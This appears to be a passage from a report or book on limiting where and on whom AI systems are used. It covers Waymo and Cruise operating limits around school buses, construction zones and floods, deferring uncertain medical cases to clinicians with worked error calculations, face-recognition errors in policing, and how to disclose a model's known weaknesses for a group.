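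A company can usually tell which language someone is writing in, so it could block the languages in which its safeguards are weak. This would stop some attackers, though many could switch to another language. It would also deny the chatbot to millions of people who had done nothing wrong and might have no good alternative in their own language. Translating each message into English and checking the translation is less drastic. This method still needs testing with native speakers, since a machine translation may make an indirect expression of despair sound harmless.

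### When a restriction is workable

Restricting which people a system is used on is workable if someone can determine who belongs to the excluded group, that group has an adequate alternative, and someone is able and willing to enforce the restriction. Whether the exclusion is just is a separate question, discussed earlier. The table applies these tests to the examples.

| Restriction | Can anyone establish membership? | Is the alternative adequate? | Who enforces it? |
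|---|---|---|---|
| DermaSensor only for patients aged 40 or over | Yes, from the date of birth | Uncertain, because primary care doctors miss many melanomas | The doctor |
| A second reading of DERM's results for black or brown skin | Mostly, but type IV skin is a grey area | Probably, if the reviewer has experience with dark skin | Each hospital |
| X-ray software only for adults | Yes, from the image file | Yes, if a radiologist can read children's X-rays promptly | The doctor, or the software if it checks age |
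| No open-ended chat for under-18s | Only by estimating age or checking identity | Depends on why the teenager was using it | The company, though teenagers can go elsewhere |
| Blocking languages with weak safeguards | Yes, from the text | Often not | The company |

The age limit on X-ray software works best because a computer can check the patient's age and a radiologist can usually take over. DERM's second reading could work nearly as well if the software could not discharge a patient until staff had recorded the patient's skin type and, where necessary, a reviewer had approved the decision. The ban on teenagers' chats is much harder to enforce. A company that relies on it should still make the adult version reasonably safe for a 15-year-old, because some 15-year-olds will be using it.

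## Restricting where and when a vehicle drives

A car company can't choose which pedestrians its cars meet, so if the cars handle some pedestrians badly, the company has to limit where, when and how fast the cars drive. It sets the outermost limits in the operational design domain (ODD).

### How an ODD is written and enforced

Waymo's ODD statement for California, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025, covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and at every hour. A map shows the areas where the cars may drive. The only weather the statement excludes is widespread snow and ice.

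Waymo needs the DMV's approval to go beyond the limits in this statement but can add restrictions without it, so the company itself sets most of the limits that affect a given trip. The statement doesn't mention school buses, construction zones or floods, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with all three while driving inside their approved ODD.

A company can enforce limits on where and when its cars drive both before and during a trip. Before the trip, its software checks the pickup and drop-off points against the map and plans a route using only the roads open to its cars at that hour. Removing a road from the map creates a geofence, because the planner can no longer choose that road. During the trip, the car checks for conditions outside its limits. If it finds any, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over and stopping.

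Limits based on a clock, a map or a weather forecast are more reliable than limits that depend on the car recognising a condition, because the car may be bad at recognising it. A rule against entering construction zones won't stop a car that doesn't recognise the cones. Stopping can also create a new hazard, for example in a freeway lane or at a flooded junction.

Waymo used the first approach after one of its empty cars came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the company used weather-related controls and map changes that same day to restrict its cars when and where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

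Limiting the hours a vehicle drives is just as practical. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had separate day and night service areas in San Francisco. In a December filing with the state's utilities regulator, Cruise (2022) described a night service for university students that covered nearly all of the city between 9 p.m. and 5:30 a.m.

### Turning a failure for children into a limit

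Suppose a company finds that its cars often detect children late. It looks for places and times where children are likely to step in front of a car, and the obvious choice is the streets around schools at the start and end of the school day.

In a hypothetical example, the fleet makes 10,000 trips on a school day, 2,000 of them during the three hours when most children travel to or from school. Of those, 150 start or end within 200 metres of a school and another 450 pass within that distance of one. Over a year, the fleet would have 100 dangerous encounters, in which a child steps out so close to a car that a late reaction could cause a collision. Thirty would happen near schools during school travel hours, 20 elsewhere during those hours, and 50 at other times. The table compares some possible limits.

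| Limit | Trips lost per school day | Trips rerouted or slowed per school day | Dangerous encounters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| No driving near schools during school travel hours | 150 | 450 | About 70 |
| No driving anywhere in the city during those hours | 2,000 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 km/h near schools during those hours | 0 | 600 | 100, of which 30 at lower speed |
| 25 km/h on all residential streets at all times | 0 | Most | 100, most of them at lower speed |

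Closing the streets near schools loses the company 1.5% of its trips and leaves 70% of the danger, because children also cross roads near parks, shops and their own homes. The remaining danger would be slightly above 70%, since rerouted cars would meet some children on other streets. Over a school year of 180 days, the company would give up 27,000 trips to avoid 30 encounters, or 900 trips for each one. Extending the ban to the whole city would mean giving up another 333,000 trips to avoid 20 more encounters, or nearly 17,000 trips for each one. Doubling the radius around each school would roughly quadruple the closed area.

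A lower speed makes the encounters less dangerous but doesn't prevent them. The next table covers a case where a child steps out 10 metres ahead of the car. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier stopping-distance example, with a half-second delay before the brakes take effect.

| Speed | Car detects the child at once | Car detects the child 0.4 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | Hits the child at 28 km/h | Hits the child at 40 km/h |
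| 30 km/h | Stops with 0.9 m to spare | Hits the child at 21 km/h |
| 25 km/h | Stops with 3.1 m to spare | Stops with 0.3 m to spare |

At 25 km/h, the car can make up for a delay that would lead to a full-speed collision at 40 km/h. Crossing a 400-metre zone at the lower speed adds about 22 seconds to a trip. That is so little time that a company with this problem would need a good reason not to slow its cars near schools.

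Some risk remains even then. If a child stepped out 5 metres ahead, the car would hit the child at about 19 km/h even if it detected them immediately. If the car never detected the child, the lower speed would only reduce the energy of the impact, by about 60% compared with 40 km/h.

The same reasoning applies to other pedestrians and conditions. If a company's cars detect children badly only in the dark, it can apply the limit from sunset to sunrise instead of during school hours. If the cars fail to recognise workers wearing reflective strips, the company can keep the cars away from roadworks at night, provided it knows where the roadworks are.

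The effect of any such limit also depends on what replaces the driverless cars. Some of the 150 people who can't get a driverless taxi near a school will take a car with a human driver, so the closure makes children safer only if driverless cars are more dangerous to children there than human drivers are. A Waymo car struck a child outside an elementary school in January 2026. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones and many human drivers don't. Slowing the driverless cars keeps them in service, so riders don't have to switch to human drivers.

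### Cruise and children

Cruise had evidence that its cars had a weakness with children and did not restrict them. In late 2023, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents. According to one safety assessment, quoted in Gizmodo's summary, the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". According to the documents, Cruise had too few encounters with children to estimate the risk and lacked software that could reliably tell children from adults. Cruise relied partly on remote workers to identify children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h).

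Cruise replied that its software had detected children but failed to classify them as children. A car that detects a pedestrian of any kind can brake when that person moves into its path, but it can't slow down in advance for a child on the pavement, as a careful driver would, unless it classifies the pedestrian as a child. The test with the dummy also showed that detection alone didn't guarantee that the car would avoid a collision.

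The company also said that its cars beat a human benchmark in simulated and closed-course tests of critical situations involving children. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, a spokesperson put the risk of a potential collision with a child at one in every 300 million miles across the fleet and said that no such collision had happened on the road.

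Comparing the cars with human drivers is the right kind of evidence, but Cruise could not have confirmed that figure from road experience. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 300 million miles, it would have needed about 900 million miles without such a collision. Its cars had driven only a few million without a human driver. The estimate must have depended heavily on simulation. A realistic simulation would need data on how children behave, which Cruise lacked, according to the documents.

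Cruise could easily have tried a temporary limit, since it already changed its service area by time of day. Nobody outside the company could demand one, because the public didn't know about the weakness. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars that autumn, but for a different reason, after one dragged a pedestrian and the state accused the company of withholding footage.

### School buses in Austin

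From September 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses that were flashing their red lights and had extended their stop arms, then drove past them. Texas requires drivers to stop for these signals so that children can cross. People outside Waymo could see the failure because the buses had cameras.

The cause was a conflict between two rules in the software. Waymo designs its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

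On 20 November, the school district's lawyers wrote that cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Austin ISD demanded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

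The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," as quoted in Futurism's *Straight Bussin*. Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It also said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

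The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was already investigating. Four days after the district's letter, its head of defect investigations emailed Waymo, under the title *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, to ask whether it had stopped driving at the times the district had requested or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but this changed nothing on the road because all of them had been running the new software since 17 November.

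Five of the district's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some cars didn't get the update until 17 November, so the cars in some of these five cases may not have been updated. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence against the fix. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*). Another violation followed on 12 January 2026, when a remote worker wrongly told a waiting car that the bus's signals were not active.

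By late January, the district had counted 23 violations and was still asking for a halt, according to Education Week (2026). Four of them occurred in the about six school weeks since the district's November letter, when the earlier rate would have produced nine. The update probably reduced the problem without ending it, although a drop of that size could also be due to chance.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is difficult to check. The recall report says the company's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, but doesn't give the rates. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports just over 7,000 illegal passes by all vehicles in the district. If that count covers the same period, Waymo's cars made about 0.3% of them. They did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic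 that met a stopped bus, and neither side has published that share.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In mid-April 2026, some of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, and the company restricted freeway driving in that city. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

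According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. On 16 June, Waymo started installing new software meant to keep cars out of these zones and to detect when they were inside one (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). It later reopened its freeway service.

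The fix didn't work well enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In May, the company had stopped freeway driving a day after the Bay Area incident, but this time it continued until the state acted.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson said the department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get past police slowing traffic on Interstate 280. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban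 applies to both of the company's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing.

Waymo then stopped its freeway service everywhere, although California had no power to require this in other states. This made sense because the cars run much the same software in every city. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the service had operated in five of the company's 13 areas. Rides on ordinary streets continue, as do freeway tests with a trained person behind the wheel, so customers lose some long trips, and others take longer.

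Most stretches of freeway have no construction on any given day, so the ban covers far more road than the places where the cars may fail. For planned closures, Waymo could restrict only the affected stretches if road agencies told it in time to change its maps. But crews start late, finish early and move cones, and police create traffic breaks without notice. A ban on whole freeways is the only limit that doesn't depend on the cars recognising a closed lane, which they can't do reliably.

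Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It has also cited a 95% reduction in serious crashes across its driverless miles. But it had offered public freeway rides for only about a year, with a long break in the middle, so that figure mostly reflects other roads and is very weak evidence about the risk to road workers in construction zones.

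At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes. It still has no final fix, so for now it is keeping the vehicles off freeways. It filed a second recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem it had already corrected with new software.

### Flooded streets

Waymo's April restrictions, which concerned floods on faster roads, were a stopgap. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo hadn't yet supplied a final remedy and would have to amend its report.

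On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the forecast and put fewer cars on the road, but it didn't stop the service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car blocked traffic at a flooded junction in San Francisco and another broke down at a second junction. The April limits on faster roads may not have covered these city streets.

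Waymo acted earlier when another storm and unusually high tides were on the way, announcing on Sunday 22 November that it would suspend Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that San Francisco's mayor thanked the company. The approved ODD still includes all rain, so the decision to stop was entirely Waymo's.

A company can more easily accept a limit on driving during floods than one on driving during school hours. A storm lasts a few days, city officials were already asking people to stay at home, and a stranded car costs the company money and embarrasses it. Stopping during school hours would have kept Waymo's cars off Austin's roads for about eight hours every school day, including both rush hours, with no end date. It would mainly have protected children outside the car, who don't pay for rides.

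### Average safety and the duty to stop

Waymo's crash record is evidence about whether its cars should be on the road at all, but the school district wanted to know whether the cars should be near its buses before they could reliably stop for them.

Waymo was right that taking its cars off the road has a drawback. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same stopped school bus that a Waymo car passed, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. If the district had got the halt it wanted, some Waymo passengers would have ridden with drivers like these instead.

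The company's own figures allow a rough estimate of how many injuries a halt would cause. They imply 86 fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, or about one fewer for every 3.2 million miles. If its Austin cars drive 100,000 miles a week during the hours the district named, and human drivers would drive all of those miles instead, a ten-week halt would cause about 0.3 extra pedestrian injuries. At 1.5 violations a week, it would also prevent 15 illegal passes. If all injuries count equally, the halt is worthwhile only if each pass has more than about a 2% chance of injuring a child. At the lower violation rate after the November update, the chance would have to be more than about 5%.

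Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below those levels. No one was hurt in the 23 recorded violations, but that is consistent with a risk of up to 12% per violation. The calculation also leaves out injuries to people in cars and illegal passes by the replacement drivers. Including either would help Waymo's case, while giving more weight to a child's injury would help the district's. Some critics reject the comparison altogether. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) argues that we don't yet know whether driverless cars are safer. However, the IIHS research described earlier is good independent evidence that Waymo's are.

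The district was right that a good average safety record doesn't excuse a driver from stopping for a school bus. A person with 30 years of safe driving still gets a ticket for failing to stop, because children cross assuming that everyone will. Waymo more or less conceded this when one of its product managers told Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars had to follow the rules as well.

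The district also had a good reason to treat a fleet more strictly than a person. An official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Ticketing one car doesn't fix the software, so every car can repeat the mistake until the company changes it. Matching the average human driver is also a low standard when thousands of people break the rule, and the competent driver described in the UN regulation would stop for the bus.

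But the district asked for too much. No company can guarantee that its cars will never break a rule, so the condition for ending the halt could have kept the cars off the road indefinitely. The request also covered the whole city, although the failure happened only near stopped school buses.

A narrower limit would have met most of both sides' concerns. The district knows its bus routes and timetable, and Waymo has shown that it can keep its cars off particular roads at particular times. If a tenth of the 100,000 weekly miles were on streets where a bus was due, closing only those streets to Waymo's cars would lead to about 0.03 more pedestrian injuries over ten weeks and prevent most of the illegal passes. That would be worthwhile even if each pass had only a 0.2% chance of injuring a child. Buses run late, so Waymo would have to close each street for longer than the timetable suggests,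 but even doubling the closures would raise the chance of injury needed to justify them only to about 0.4%.

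## Handing uncertain cases to a person

To restrict a system by age, skin type or street, someone has to know in advance where it is weak. With deferral, the software handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. This can protect patients in a badly served group without anyone having to identify them, if the software's confidence drops when it is wrong and the person makes fewer mistakes on those cases than the software would.

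### How a cut-off works

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, study the standard method. The model estimates a probability for each possible answer and picks the likeliest. Its confidence depends on that answer's probability, *p*:

confidence = ½ log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This is zero when *p* is 50% and about 1.1 when *p* is 90%. The developer chooses a cut-off, and a person takes every case that falls below it. Two figures then describe the result:

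coverage = cases the model keeps / all cases

error on kept cases = wrong answers among kept cases / cases the model keeps

If a model keeps 700 of 1,000 X-rays and gets 14 of them wrong, its coverage is 70% and its error on kept cases is 2%. A developer should report both, because almost any model looks accurate if it keeps only the ten easiest X-rays.

Neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers. One remedy is to train several versions of a model and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But if all the versions were trained on data from the same few children, they may make the same mistake.

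### Why one cut-off can widen the gap

Suppose a hospital uses one cut-off for 1,000 adults' X-rays and 1,000 children's, and its doctors misread 10% of X-rays in either group.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors without deferral | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| X-rays the model keeps | 700 | 700 |
| Errors among the X-rays it keeps | 14 (2%) | 210 (30%) |
| Doctors' errors on the other 300 | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
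| Total errors with deferral | 44 (4.4%) | 240 (24%) |
| Errors if doctors read everything | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

For adults, 86 of the model's 100 errors are among the X-rays it hands over to doctors. For children, its confidence is as high when it is wrong as when it is right, so the 30% of X-rays it hands over contain only 30% of its errors. Total errors across both groups fall from 400 to 284, but the hospital misreads more than twice as many children's X-rays as it would with doctors alone.

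A stricter cut-off for children wouldn't solve this. Each extra 100 X-rays sent to doctors would remove 20 errors, but so would 100 picked at random. Children would do as well as they do with doctors only if the hospital sent all the children's X-rays to doctors.

Jones and colleagues tested models on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models deferred more cases, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose less than for the others or fell. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

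In the X-ray dataset, many patients with fluid around the lung already had a chest tube to drain it, and models can learn to rely on the tube. Models that do this perform badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. Deferring more cases sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy for these patients.

The paper's mathematics helps to explain why accuracy can fall. A case's margin is the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a cut-off *τ*, the model keeps right answers with margins of at least *τ* and wrong answers with margins of −*τ* or below, so

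accuracy on kept cases = share above *τ* / (share above *τ* + share below −*τ*)

For many symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising the cut-off improves a group's accuracy if the model was initially right at least half the time, and reduces it otherwise. If margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off of 1 raises accuracy from 90% to 98% in a well-served group, but lowers it from 40% to 32% in a group the model usually gets wrong. MedGemma, for example, was usually wrong about patients with collapsed lungs.

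One remedy is to make the model's accuracy more equal across groups before adding deferral. When Jones and colleagues used worst-group training, which requires group labels, deferring more cases improved accuracy for every group, though the worst-served group still gained slightly less than it should have on two datasets. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021), Joshua Lee, Yuheng Bu and colleagues instead trained models so that a given score would correspond to the same chance of being right in every group.

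### Other ways to choose the cases

A fixed cut-off ignores how good the person is. In learning to defer, the developer trains the system on cases that include both the true answer and the answer a clinician gave. The ideal rule is to hand over a case if

chance the person is right > chance the model is right

If a model has a 70% chance of being right about an X-ray and doctors get 60% of similar X-rays right, the model should handle the case, even though a 90% cut-off would send it to a doctor. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a method for training a model with a rule that hands over cases on this basis. But the method needs clinicians' answers for enough patients in the affected group, and it minimises total errors, so a small group has little influence on the rule. The rule also goes out of date if the doctors' accuracy changes, for example because the hospital's only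 specialist in children's X-rays leaves.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs measures how far a case is from the training data. One common version uses the model's numerical summary of an image, *z*, the average summary of the training images, *m*, and a matrix *S* that records how those numbers vary together:

distance² = (*z* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *m*)

The developer calculates this distance for ordinary images that weren't used in training, finds the value that 95% of them fall below, and sends any new image above that value to a person. This should catch an X-ray of the wrong body part. It may not catch a child's chest, because the summary comes from a model that learned little about children.

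Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. Instead of a single answer, the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. The developer can apply the guarantee to each group separately. For the team whose test included 40 children with pneumonia, the procedure would be:

1. For each of the 40, calculate 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to pneumonia.
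2. Sort the results from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, take the one in position (40 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 37th. Call its value *q*.
3. For a new child, include pneumonia in the set if 1 − *p* is no greater than *q*.
4. Do the same for "no pneumonia", using healthy children. If the set contains both answers or neither, send the X-ray to a radiologist.

If new patients resemble those in the test, the set will include pneumonia for at least 90% of sick children on average. A single *q* calculated from 1,000 sick adults and 40 sick children doesn't ensure this. The sets could include pneumonia for 91% of the adults and only 65% of the children and still reach 90% overall.

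However, the guarantee holds only on average over all the samples of 40 children the team might have drawn. With the sample the team has, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 80% to 97%. The guarantee also does little to limit errors in the cases the model decides alone. Suppose that out of 100 sick children, 60 get a set with both answers and 40 get a single answer, which is wrong for 10. The sets contain the truth 90% of the time, but the model is wrong for a quarter of the sick children whose X-rays no radiologist reads.

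Equal guarantees can also make people's decisions less equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Jesse Cresswell and colleagues gave people prediction sets to help with a task. Groups that are harder for the model tend to get larger sets, which help the person deciding less.

### Safety nets for the affected group

A hospital that knows which group its model serves badly can use group membership, rather than the model's confidence, to decide which cases to hand to a person. *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) proposes mitigated deployment, which builds safety nets into the clinical workflow instead of leaving underrepresented groups out. This approach relies on people and software working together, and on using data from real patients to keep improving the model for every group.

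The second reading of DERM's results for black or brown skin is a safety net of this kind. Reviewers overruled DERM often enough to show that they weren't simply approving its results, but the number of times they overruled it doesn't show how often they were right.

In the two-group example, the model finds 60 of the 100 cases in group B, and clinicians working alone find 70. Suppose a clinician reads every group B test that the model clears. Even if the clinicians' 70 cases include all 60 that the model found, they would find 10 of the 40 it missed, so the total would be at least 70 as long as they read as carefully as before. If the model and the clinicians tend to miss different cases, the total could be about 88.

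But if the clinicians trust the model's "clear" result and find only 4 of the 40, the total is 64, and group B is worse off than without the model. This safeguard therefore depends on how carefully the clinicians review the tests. It also saves little staff time, since most people in the group are healthy and the clinicians still read nearly all their tests. Patients may get false alarms from both the model and the clinician.

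### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

A person can also make the mistake that deferral is meant to prevent. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

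Waymo's system sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed. There was no crash. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, and it is not clear why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

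Deferral introduced the error here, since the car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was. Whether Waymo should let a single "No" send a car past a bus depends on how much evidence the car already has. Suppose its software puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

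(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That chance is far too high for a car to drive past children. If a second assistant also answered "No", and the two made mistakes independently, the chance would fall below 0.4%. The second answer would add much less if both assistants saw the same unclear video. Asking twice would take longer, but waiting needlessly behind a bus does far less harm than passing one that is loading children.

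### Officers who trust a face match

British police also rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. When a search of the Police National Database returns possible matches, a trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, a match is only one piece of intelligence in a wider investigation.

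The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that officers don't always treat it that way. They sometimes placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without enough checks, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Forces also failed to log some searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Ministers had asked the inspectorate to examine whether the algorithm's bias had affected people, which is hard to establish when records are missing.

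Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Someone had to decide whether a face was the right one in about 216,000 searches. If officers wrongly accepted a match in 1% of those, they would make about 2,200 mistakes a year.

Equally careful checking for everyone would reduce mistakes without removing the gap between groups. If officers caught 90% of the false matches in each group, the number left uncaught would be a tenth of the original for both Black and white people, and the ratio between the two numbers would stay the same.

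Officers may also find these mistakes hard to catch, because the software picks people who look like the suspect, and comparing the faces again repeats much of the same test. Independent evidence, such as an alibi or the person's height, is a better check, but only if police act on it. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes a man who was taken into custody even though he offered police evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, which happened 100 miles away. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, and they have now taken another.

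A man arrested in New York in April 2025 after a face recognition search told reporters he was 6 foot 2 and the suspect was 5 foot 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face matches, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The real number may be higher, because people may never learn that software led the police to them.

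### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Doctors who review a model's cases often see its answer before they form their own opinion. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, one of which treated an age of 80 or over as a sign of pneumonia. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

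The researchers also tried showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model. The clinicians' accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement from adding the explanations could have been due to chance. A hospital therefore can't assume that an explanation will help its doctors notice when a model is failing a particular group.

The form of an AI system's advice can affect whether people adopt its bias. Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for Black or Muslim men. When the model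 flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, this bias did not appear.

Even a fair model can widen a gap in accuracy once people use it. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Matthew Groh and colleagues tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors on photographs of skin diseases. Without help, both groups of doctors were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from a model that worked about equally well across skin tones improved both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but primary care doctors improved more on light skin than on dark.

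All three experiments used simulated cases, so they don't show how many real patients would be harmed. A doctor with a real patient can order more tests, but may also be more tired and have less time. The results still support asking the reviewer to record an opinion before seeing the model's answer, especially when the reviewer is there to protect a group for which the model works poorly.

### When deferral protects a group

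For a given group, let *c* be coverage, *e* the model's error rate on the cases it keeps, *h* the person's error rate on the cases handed over, and *b* the error rate without the system. Deferral leaves the group with fewer errors than before if

*c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *h* < *b*

For the adults in the earlier table, the left side is 4.4% and *b* is 10%, so deferral helps them. For the children, the left side is 24%, so deferral harms them, even though the doctors perform equally well for both groups.

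The developer has to measure *h* under real working conditions, including the time pressure and whatever the software shows the person. Cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. If doctors misread 25% of the adults' deferred X-rays instead of 10%, the total error rate for adults would rise to 8.9%, and most of the benefit would disappear.

The model's error rate on the cases it handles alone is easier to overlook, because nobody normally checks them. A hospital can estimate this rate by sending a random sample of the group's high-confidence cases to a specialist who doesn't see the model's answer. The hospital would need 29 such cases without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 10%. To show the same for the rate of missed disease, it would need all 29 cases to be patients who have the disease.

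Deferral can also make one group wait longer. If a model hands over 60% of children's X-rays and 10% of adults', and the only radiologist who reads children's X-rays works only on weekdays, a child who arrives on Friday night may wait until Monday. The hospital would need weekend cover, or a rule that sends any child with worrying symptoms to the doctor on duty without waiting for the X-ray report.

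## Disclosing a known failure and the legal duties that follow

A radiologist who doesn't know that a model often misses pneumonia in children has no reason to read children's X-rays more carefully. Someone has to disclose the failure, and the wording largely determines whether the people who are told can act on it.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A useful disclosure names the affected group, gives the error rate with its confidence interval, and compares it with the baseline. It also says what to do instead and when the developer will next test the system. Suppose the developer in the two-group example had tested the first model and the clinicians on the same 400 cases from group B. It could write:

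> Do not use version 2.1 of this model on patients in group B. Have a clinician read their tests without the model. In a test of 400 group B patients with the disease, the model detected it in 240 (60%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 65%). Clinicians detected it in 280 of the same patients (70%, interval 65% to 74%). False alarms were about equal for the model and the clinicians. We will test a new version on at least 400 further group B cases by 30 June 2027 and publish the result.

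Many developers would write only that the model "may be less accurate in some patients", which is true, but a hospital can't act on it. Even a warning that the model "may be less accurate in group B" would be true of the better version, which finds 75% of cases in B and 90% in A, so a hospital that read only this warning wouldn't know whether to use the model on group B.

In February 2021, the FDA warned that skin pigmentation could affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. It said that when an oximeter reads 90%, the true oxygen saturation is generally between 86% and 94%, but it gave no separate range for darker skin. A nurse whose Black patient had a reading of 92% would know to be careful, but couldn't tell from the warning when to order a blood test.

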